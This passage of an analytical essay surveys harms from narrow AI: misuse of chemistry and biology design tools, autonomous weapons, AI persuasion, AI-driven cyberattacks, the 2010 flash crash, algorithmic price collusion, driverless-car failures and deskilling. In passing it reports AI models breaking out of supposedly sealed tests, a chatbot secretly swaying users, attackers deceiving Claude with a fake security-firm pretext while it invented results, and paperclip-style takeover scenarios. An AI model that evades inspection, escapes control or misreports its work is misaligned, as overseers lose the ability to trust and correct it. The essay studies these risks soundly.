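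Russell's question shows that Dennett's slogan about tools and colleagues doesn't cover every system. An agent that books trains or runs experiments is not a colleague in Dennett's sense, because it can't take responsibility. But it acts without a person having to carry out its advice, so the precautions that suit a tool are too weak for it. Chalmers gave the example of Tesla's cars, which at first only displayed a route, until the company added a button that let the car follow the route by itself on some roads.

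This matters because people check tools on the assumption that their faults are accidental. If a program makes 100 bad decisions, an inspector who examines a random 5% of its work has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. The calculation fails if the program behaves differently when it detects an inspection. Jones and colleagues asked their students whether the advisor that was always wrong had made honest errors or had instructions to mislead. The students rated the two explanations 5.7 and 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they couldn't tell instructed deception from honest error.

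The two mistakes cause different kinds of harm. Trusting a chatbot too much mostly leads to many separate errors that people can often catch, as judges caught the invented cases. Underestimating an agent can mean that nobody limits its access or watches what it does, so a single failure can spread a long way before anyone notices. In 2026, for example, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests that their developers thought were sealed off. Researchers have measured excessive trust in many experiments, while the case that underestimation is dangerous rests mostly on reasoning and a few incidents. But experiments with students are least likely to reveal rare and serious failures, so this difference in evidence doesn't show that underestimation is the smaller danger.

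Dennett's inverted Turing test may also do moral harm, because it would train operators to refuse to see a person in something that behaves like one. Dennett admitted that this is "an ugly talent" that smacks of racism, and that many people would find it repugnant to cultivate. Chalmers argues that if an AI system is conscious, people have to consider its interests and can't simply use it as a tool. Dennett would rather nobody built such a system, but if one ever did appear, the trained operators would be the people least likely to notice.

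The same person can make both mistakes about one system. A manager might give an AI agent the company's credit card because its messages sound sensible, and set no spending limit because they think of it as only software. Checking the agent's reports would help with the first mistake, but only a limit on the card would protect the company from the second.

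## Harm from limited systems that nobody has misunderstood

AI systems can do harm even when nobody misunderstands what they are, so a spending limit on an agent's company card would be useful even if the manager understood the agent perfectly. Some people use AI systems to hurt or control others. Some systems work as their owners intended until they meet conditions that nobody foresaw. Others work so well that people forget how to manage without them. Dennett thought misplaced trust was the chief danger, but Wiener was more worried about the people who would own the machines.

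### Wiener's warning

In December 1948 Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict the behaviour of whole populations and help the state steer them. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that such a machine would be far too crude to take over by itself. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he wrote that the real danger was that some people would use machines "helpless by themselves" to "increase their control over the rest of the race". He added that political leaders might not need the machines if their methods of government were just as narrow and indifferent to people.

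Dennett wrote in 2019 that these dangers were already "pervasive". His example was forged recordings, but policing provides better evidence. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology with records of unrest. Local authorities bought more of it after protests. Afterwards, weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to fewer protests in places that had bought more. Authorities that buy the technology probably also hire more police, so the technology may not be the only cause of the reduction.

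Facial recognition is very narrow, since the program only matches a picture of a face to a name. The harm it does doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding it, because people who know exactly what the cameras can do have the most reason to stay at home.

### Design tools for chemistry and biology

The owners of a narrow system can understand how it works and still overlook how others might use it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked it to speak about misuse, which its scientists said they had never considered. To prepare, they used their software to look for toxic compounds instead. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the program generated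 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that appeared to be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that this took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. Turning a listed compound into a weapon would also be hard. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used a nerve agent that chemists had known about since the 1930s, and its difficulties were in production and delivery. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how many people could carry out a chemical attack. But it does show that a program without general intelligence, which can only propose and score molecules, can be as useful for designing poisons as for designing drugs. Urbina and colleagues called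 it a "wake-up call" and recommended a hotline for reporting misuse, better ethical training for scientists, and more control over who can use such models.

Biologists have similar tools for designing proteins and whole genomes. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and the AI's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. The same year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the potential for misuse of 57 leading biological AI tools. They put 13 in the group that most urgently needed attention, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to download.

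Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some of the screening software. Before publishing, they worked with the software's suppliers to fix the problem, and the improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins. The study is evidence that the weakness was real and that defenders can respond quickly when someone finds one before an attacker does.

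These design tools are narrow, and they mostly help people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. A general-purpose model might help people without that expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The greatest concern is therefore that a general-purpose model could explain to an unskilled person how to use these design tools.

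### Autonomous weapons

A weapon needs even less general ability than a drug-discovery program. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. It can do nothing else. More recent drones recognise vehicles or people in a video picture. In Ukraine, an operator often chooses the target and software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The average number of drones needed for one hit is:

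drones per hit = 1 / probability of a hit

At the midpoint of each range, the number falls from 1 / 0.15, or nearly seven, to 1 / 0.75, or fewer than two. Although this software does not understand what a war is, it gives an army the effect of a force several times larger.

In Brockman's transcript of the Brooklyn debate, Chalmers expects the human operator to disappear gradually. At first, AI would advise soldiers about targets. Because machines would become much faster at the job, an army in a serious conflict would have strong reasons to let them fire on their own. Jamming creates a similar incentive, since a drone that needs no instructions can operate without a radio link.

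Autonomous weapons relate to Wiener's warning because governments have always needed people to do their fighting. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, soldiers from an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with enough autonomous weapons would depend less on anyone's consent. This effect has not yet been observed, and existing autonomous weapons still need many people to build, transport, launch and repair them, any of whom could refuse.

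### Persuasion

Language models are a borderline case, because they are broad systems even when used for one purpose. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

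Chatbots seem to persuade best when they argue openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

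The second result matters more here because it shows that a chatbot can change people's minds without hiding its purpose, so laws that make chatbots identify themselves may do little to reduce their influence. The first result is reassuring for any one user, but a popular chatbot can reach far more people than a campaign can persuade to sit through a political argument. If the effects simply add up, secretly influencing 10 million users by 1 point each would move opinion as much as openly influencing about 476,000 people by 21 points each. However, a 1-point effect is hard to distinguish from zero, so this estimate is unreliable.

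Hackenburg's group had earlier tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people to find out what makes chatbots persuasive (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). Models persuaded mainly by producing a lot of factual claims. Training them to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. Tailoring the message to the individual made much less difference. With the right training, a small open model could be about as persuasive as a much larger one.

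Persuasion doesn't require the most capable systems, but it probably requires some breadth. To answer whatever objection a voter raises, a chatbot needs information about taxes, hospitals and immigration, and has to follow a conversation about them. No chess engine or facial-recognition program could do that. Persuasion is therefore weaker evidence that *narrow* systems are dangerous than the drug-discovery experiment is.

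### Lloyd's mindless malware

Lloyd granted in 2019 that cyberspace was full of harmful programs, but he described them as viruses notable for their "malign mindlessness". 

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 supports Lloyd's description. This self-copying program encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to restore them. English hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry had no intelligence. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, on machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

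On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, in many sectors, according to the summary in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Security professionals had built this kind of software to test their clients' defences, and attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. This fits a remark of Wiener's, quoted by Dennett, that in the long run arming ourselves is no different from arming our enemies.

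These agents have some intelligence, unlike WannaCry, but they are not superintelligent. According to the NCSC, they search more exhaustively than human attackers, work faster and learn from their failures immediately. However, they exploited no new weaknesses, their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and they made so much noise that defenders could easily detect them. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

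Attacks can become much more common without becoming any cleverer, simply because they cost less:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost

Suppose that one attempt in a thousand to break into a company's systems succeeds and brings in £50,000. Each attempt is then worth £50 on average. If an attempt takes £500 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses £450 on average and has no reason to try. If an AI agent can do it for £5, the attacker makes £45 on average and has reason to try every company in the country. A neglected password or an outdated server can therefore be dangerous now, even though it was just as weak five years ago.

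Attackers have also been giving models more of the work. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations. They told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and it carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Anthropic reported that only a few of the attempts succeeded and that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. People still made the main decisions, which is consistent with the NCSC's prediction earlier in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

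Lloyd's picture may soon need more revision. In its annual review in early November 2026, the NCSC still expected AI mostly to improve existing tactics rather than find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Yet the week before, governments and companies had been hurrying to repair two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in a programming language used by 70% of websites. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. Although this was only a test, it suggests that attackers will not always be limited to familiar weaknesses.

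Lloyd was right that a program can do enormous damage without being intelligent, but he wrongly suggested that the only alternative to a mindless virus is a superintelligence. The agents of 2026 run on general-purpose models that still fall short of people in many ways. They are evidence about broad systems, and WannaCry remains the better example of harm from a narrow one.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

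In all these cases somebody intended the harm, or at least the persuasion, but narrow programs can also cause trouble when every owner has an ordinary, legal purpose. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Much of the trading was in E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

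1. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
2. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs typically hold a contract only briefly, bought many of these. At 2:41 they began selling them again.
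3. The firms' programs passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which increased the trading volume. The mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
4. Most other buyers had withdrawn. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%.
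5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.
6. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had shut down because prices were moving outside their normal limits. Some orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture changed hands for one cent.

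The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and had regained most of that by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

A simplified model shows why the rule in the first step was dangerous. Suppose that traders resell each contract the program sells h more times within the minute. Then:

next minute's volume = other trading + 0.09 × (1 + h) × this minute's volume

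If nobody resells the contracts, volume settles at about 10% above normal. If traders resell each one five times, it settles at about 2.2 times normal, and the program sells about twice as fast as it would with no reselling. If they resell each one more than about ten times, volume keeps growing until something stops it. Much of the volume that afternoon came from programs selling to one another, but whoever wrote the rule had probably assumed that high volume meant plenty of willing buyers, as it usually does.

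Economists and traders still argue about how much the mutual fund's program mattered, and the exchange denied that the program was the cause. American prosecutors later put part of the blame on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who admitted placing large orders that he meant to cancel. This dispute over each participant's share of the blame hardly affects the main point. When the mutual fund company sold a similar number of contracts earlier that year, people made some of the decisions and the sale took more than five hours, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

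These programs were about as narrow as software can be, and nobody mistook any of them for a mind. The selling rule fits in one sentence. Wiener advised against letting a machine that follows instructions literally decide anything before people had examined the laws that govern it. That advice would have helped only partly, because each firm could examine its own program but not everyone else's.

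### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Harm from interacting programs can be gradual. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Two firms sold similar products, and in each period each firm's program chose one of fifteen prices, using only the prices both had charged in the previous period. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

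The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of training by reward. Q is a program's running estimate of its long-term profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. After each period it updates the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The number α sets the weight given to the latest experience, and δ sets the weight given to later profits relative to immediate ones. A program tries prices almost at random at first, then gradually shifts to choosing the price with the highest Q.

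Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale from ordinary competition to monopoly:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the firms compete fully, and 1 means they earn as much as a single monopolist would. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the basic version, each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was about 1.5 and the monopoly price about 1.9, so customers paid considerably more than the competitive price.

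The programs had learned to punish undercutting. When Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in response, and the two returned to high prices over the next several periods. Without this test, the high prices might only have meant that the programs were bad at competing. Punishment keeps prices high by making undercutting less profitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 a week at the high price, and a firm that undercuts earns 14 that week but only 6 a week during the five-week price war that follows. Over the six weeks, undercutting earns 44 (14 + 5 × 6), while keeping the price high earns 60.

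The learning was slow, taking hundreds of thousands of periods on average. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, among other critics, doubt that such programs could learn to collude in a real market, where costs and customers would change long before the learning finished. This objection is weaker against better systems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices, and it reached high prices within a few hundred periods. Small changes in the wording of its instructions had a large effect on those prices. The broader system was worse for customers in that it reached high prices sooner, although narrower systems can cause the same harm.

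There is also some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to an early version of the study. Stations don't announce what software they use, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly prices moved, and they probably got some stations wrong.

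Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between companies. Two managers who each buy a pricing program, tell it to maximise profit and never speak to each other haven't agreed to anything. The law is easier to apply when competitors share a program that uses their private data. In 2024 the American Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, and the company agreed to a settlement in November 2025. But those landlords chose to pool their information, whereas the programs in Calvano's experiment learned to keep prices high without being told to.

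### Driverless cars on the freeway

A driverless car must handle more varied conditions than a pricing program, but driving is still its only skill. Waymo's safety record on ordinary roads is good. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

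On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, on the website Carscoops, reports that one had no fix yet.

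Both sets of facts can be true, because an average over millions of ordinary miles contains very little information about rare situations. Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about machine learning is fair here, though it doesn't prove general AI is impossible. A person who has never seen a particular kind of closure can usually work out what a police car parked across the road means.

It also matters that *several* cars made the mistake. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of misreading an unusual road closure, independently of one another. About ten will get it wrong, and almost never more than thirty. If 1,000 cars run the same software and there is a 1% chance that it misreads the closure, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of a thousand. Real cars approach from different angles and in different traffic,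 so they would not all fail together, but their errors are much more alike than those of separate drivers. Shared software also makes repairs easier, since one good update corrects every car.

A city with Waymo's injury record would be much safer than one with only human drivers. The freeway failures justify restricting the cars in conditions where they have little experience, as California did, but not preferring human drivers everywhere.

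### Losing the skill

Even a system that hardly ever fails can do harm if people become unable to work without it. In Brockman's transcript, Dennett calls this "the GPS problem magnified". People who use satellite navigation lose the ability to read maps or find their own way, a mechanism he summed up as "Use it or lose it." He feared that dependence on machines would make people "fragile and brittle" long before anyone built a superintelligence. In his essay he wrote that "Options become obligatory", meaning that people lose the choice.

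Dennett also asked whether anyone in the audience could still work out a square root by hand, as he had learned to do at school. This example is less worrying than he suggests. One way to find the square root of 10 is to guess 3, divide 10 by it to get 3.333, and average the two to get 3.167. Repeating the step gives 3.1623, correct to four decimal places. Anyone can relearn this from a book in five minutes. A lost skill matters more if it takes years to acquire and someone may need it at short notice.

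Research on navigation gives Dennett some support. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that, among 50 drivers, those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory. They retested 13 of them three years later, and the heavier users had declined more. But thirteen people is a very small sample, and some people may use GPS more because they are losing their sense of direction.

Medicine offers a better test, because hospitals record how well doctors do. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The detector only marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then switched it on or off according to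 the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without the detector in the three months or so before and after its introduction. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If the detector caused the fall, it led these doctors to find no adenoma in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without it.

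One possible explanation is that doctors who are used to a marker on the screen search less actively. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when a detector was on. This habit might persist when the detector is off.

But this was an observational study, so nobody had assigned the doctors to use the detector or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the detector. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors look for growths during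 withdrawal, and the time they take can strongly affect how many they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The results with the detector are another reason for doubt. Doctors who had it switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. Across twenty randomised trials, detectors had raised the rate by about 8 points. A change in the patients or the workload would explain more simply why the rates with and without the detector were both below the old one, though it is possible that the doctors got worse and the detector made up only part of the loss. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also stayed almost the same.

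If the doctors did get worse, some of those randomised trials may have overstated the detectors' benefit. A trial that compared 25.3% with 22.4% would show a gain of about 3 points from the detector, even though doctors had found more adenomas before it was installed. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility. Zhou replies that it is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had already been using AI.

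A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI detector, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

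| | Before | With the detector | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among the less experienced doctors while they had the detector. Their figure stayed fairly high afterwards, but most of that gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found growths least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12, compared with 0.70 times for the Polish doctors. So the Norwegian doctors may have lost a little skill permanently, but probably not as much as the Polish ones seemed to.

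Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using the detector on other patients during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using theirs. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the detector. The two studies also used different detectors and counted different things.

Other research is mostly reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study in which unaided detection rates did not fall, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with a detector improved doctors' later performance, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*,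 an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Dennett's prediction is plausible, but the medical evidence for it is still weak.

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose a detector raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, as in the trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. If it is off for a fraction u of the patients, the average change is:

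8 × (1 − u) − 6 × u

This is positive if u is below 8/14, or about 57%. A hospital whose detector works nearly all the time would find many more adenomas than before, even though its doctors are less skilled.

Automation is more dangerous when a failure leaves no time to recover. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave emergencies to the operator, who gets less and less practice at handling them. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to. Nobody had thought the autopilot could replace the pilots, but the co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

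Airlines have since put more emphasis on practising manual flying, and hospitals could make doctors work without a detector on some days. If the Polish result is real, though, regular practice may not be enough, because those doctors were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies unaided.

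## Whether these dangers are distinct, and how large they could be

Dennett treated the dangers of constrained AI as different from those of strong AI, but he did not explain what makes two dangers different. Three questions give a more exact test:

1. Would the harm occur if the system had no general ability?
2. Would greater generality remove the danger, leave it as it is or enlarge it?
3. Does the danger call for a different remedy?

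The dangers of narrow and general systems can differ in size without being distinct. For example, narrow systems may be enough to cause a certain harm, while general systems cause more of it.

| Danger | Without general ability | With greater generality | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | Occurs: radiologists followed a program that only graded mammograms | Mixed: fewer errors, but people rely on the system for more | Warnings about particular cases, experience of the system's failures, a person who stays accountable |
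| Misuse of a specialised tool | Occurs: a drug-discovery program proposed poisons | Grows: a general model could guide people without expertise | Checks on materials and DNA orders, limits on access |
| Interacting algorithms | Occurs: simple selling rules may have deepened the crash of 2010 | Probably stays: GPT-4 also reached high prices, and sooner | Trading halts, competition law, testing programs together |
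| Dependence | Occurs: pilots with little practice could not take over from an autopilot | Grows: people can give up more skills | Regular practice, a way to work without the system |
| A general agent that escapes human control | Does not occur, on the usual account | Grows | Limits on what the agent can reach, monitoring, training it to pursue the goals people intend |

The four dangers of limited systems have distinct causes, since each can occur without general ability. But general AI could pose them too, and would probably make two of them worse. Misplaced trust is the only one that greater generality might reduce, because people who believed a system was a strong AI would be right if it was one. They could still trust it too much or expect it to take responsibility.

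The remedies overlap more than the causes do. A company that patches its servers is safer from human hackers, computer viruses and runaway AI agents alike. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that defences against misuse will also protect people from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. But Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), expect that methods for controlling a superintelligence would mostly be useless for narrow AI, because narrow AI depends on people, and they are the ones who need watching. Both points are right. Protecting a potential target helps against any kind of attacker, whereas training an AI agent to have good goals does nothing to stop a malicious chemist.

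### Why a narrow system is unlikely to escape

The usual account of how an AI system might escape human control combines two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, summarised in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that very different goals lead to similar sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, and turns their bodies into paperclips.

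This story requires a system that has a goal, can plan, and has a broad range of skills. Without a goal, it would have no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It needs to plan because avoiding a shutdown next month may require doing something today that has nothing to do with paperclips. It needs a broad range of skills because the obstacles include passwords, suspicious engineers and unpaid electricity bills, and skill with one of these is little help with the others.

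Narrow systems lack at least one of the three properties, usually breadth. A chess engine has a goal and plans many moves ahead, but it can plan only chess moves, so it can't plan to prevent someone from switching it off. The program that sold E-Mini contracts in 2010 had a target but no ability to plan. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape and then stops, so it has no goal in the world.

A program can get out of control in a weaker sense without any of this. Nobody could recall WannaCry once it was spreading. But it couldn't respond to its opponents by trying something else, as a system that could plan would have. The first wave largely stopped when a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before attacking.

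The requirement of breadth is less certain than the other two. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a driverless car already has a goal, sub-goals and a model of its surroundings that includes itself, and that engineers could turn this limited agency into a self-targeting weapon. Kasirzadeh notes that some researchers also worry about systems with extreme ability in a single field. For example, a program far better than any person at breaking into computers might copy itself so widely that nobody could remove it, even if it could do nothing else. So human-level breadth may not be necessary, though a narrower system would have more weaknesses for people to exploit.

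In an older version of the paperclip story, which Kasirzadeh traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026 without any such takeover. Their proof shows that a system can reach a very ambitious goal without seizing resources, though it doesn't refute Minsky, whose machine would pursue the proof whatever the consequences.

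### What counts as a catastrophe

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that an event causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would count as a global catastrophe, while one causing 10,000 deaths would not. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an *existential risk* as the possibility of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

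The Air France crash, the stock-market crash of 2010 and WannaCry all fell far short of these standards.

But those examples are all of direct causes. A *direct cause* produces the catastrophe itself, while a *risk factor* makes a catastrophe from some other cause more likely. Heavy drinking is a risk factor for death in a house fire, though alcohol doesn't start many fires. The amount that a technology adds as a risk factor is roughly:

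added risk = ΔP(F) × [P(X | F) − P(X | not F)]

- X is the catastrophe.
- F is the harmful condition, such as governments that can no longer cooperate in a crisis.
- ΔP(F) is how much the technology raises the probability of that condition.
- P(X | F) is the probability of the catastrophe if the condition holds, and P(X | not F) is the probability if it doesn't.

Suppose that a global catastrophe this century has a probability of 5% if governments can't cooperate and 2% if they can, and that narrow AI raises the probability of a breakdown in cooperation from 20% to 40%. Narrow AI then raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 times the 3-point difference, or 0.6 percentage points. If its chance of causing the catastrophe directly were one in 10,000, its indirect effect would be sixty times as large. These numbers are invented, but they show why a technology that could never end civilisation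 by itself might still deserve attention from people concerned with that risk.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

Turchin and Denkenberger classify several dozen possible AI disasters by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is responsible. They distinguish three levels of power: narrow AI, "young" AI that is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself, and "mature" AI that has taken over the world. Responsibility may lie with a careless operator, a terrorist, a company that risks safety for profit, the AI itself, or many parties whose interaction produces a result nobody intends.

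Their catastrophes from narrow AI include:

- a computer virus that can adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it, and that attacks power, transport and food production together;
- a terrorist who uses narrow AI to design many dangerous pathogens and releases them at the same time;
- a wrong command to a large robotic army, or an arms race in cheap drones that leads to an accidental world war;
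- a mistake by an automated system for launching nuclear weapons;
- a government that uses surveillance to establish a worldwide dictatorship, which then collapses;
- ransomware like WannaCry, but able to use its earnings to pay people to improve it.

The nuclear example is the best evidence that a narrow system could directly cause a catastrophe, because something like it nearly happened. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors it was a malfunction. The system had no general ability, and its mistake was dangerous only because its warnings could lead commanders to launch nuclear weapons. The damage a narrow system can do depends much more on what people connect it to than on how intelligent it is.

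Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a virus that attacked only one of these fields wouldn't cause extinction, and they think killer drones would more likely add to global instability than cause a catastrophe on their own. If malicious viruses became cleverer gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could also switch off the most vulnerable machines. They argue that the real danger is a surprise attack on nearly everything at once. They expect the risk from AI to peak later, after the first system has begun to improve itself.

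As with Waymo's cars, how likely a simultaneous failure is depends on whether the systems share a weakness. Suppose that civilisation would collapse only if power, transport, communications, banking and food distribution all failed in the same week, and that each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of all five is:

0.01^5 = 10^−10

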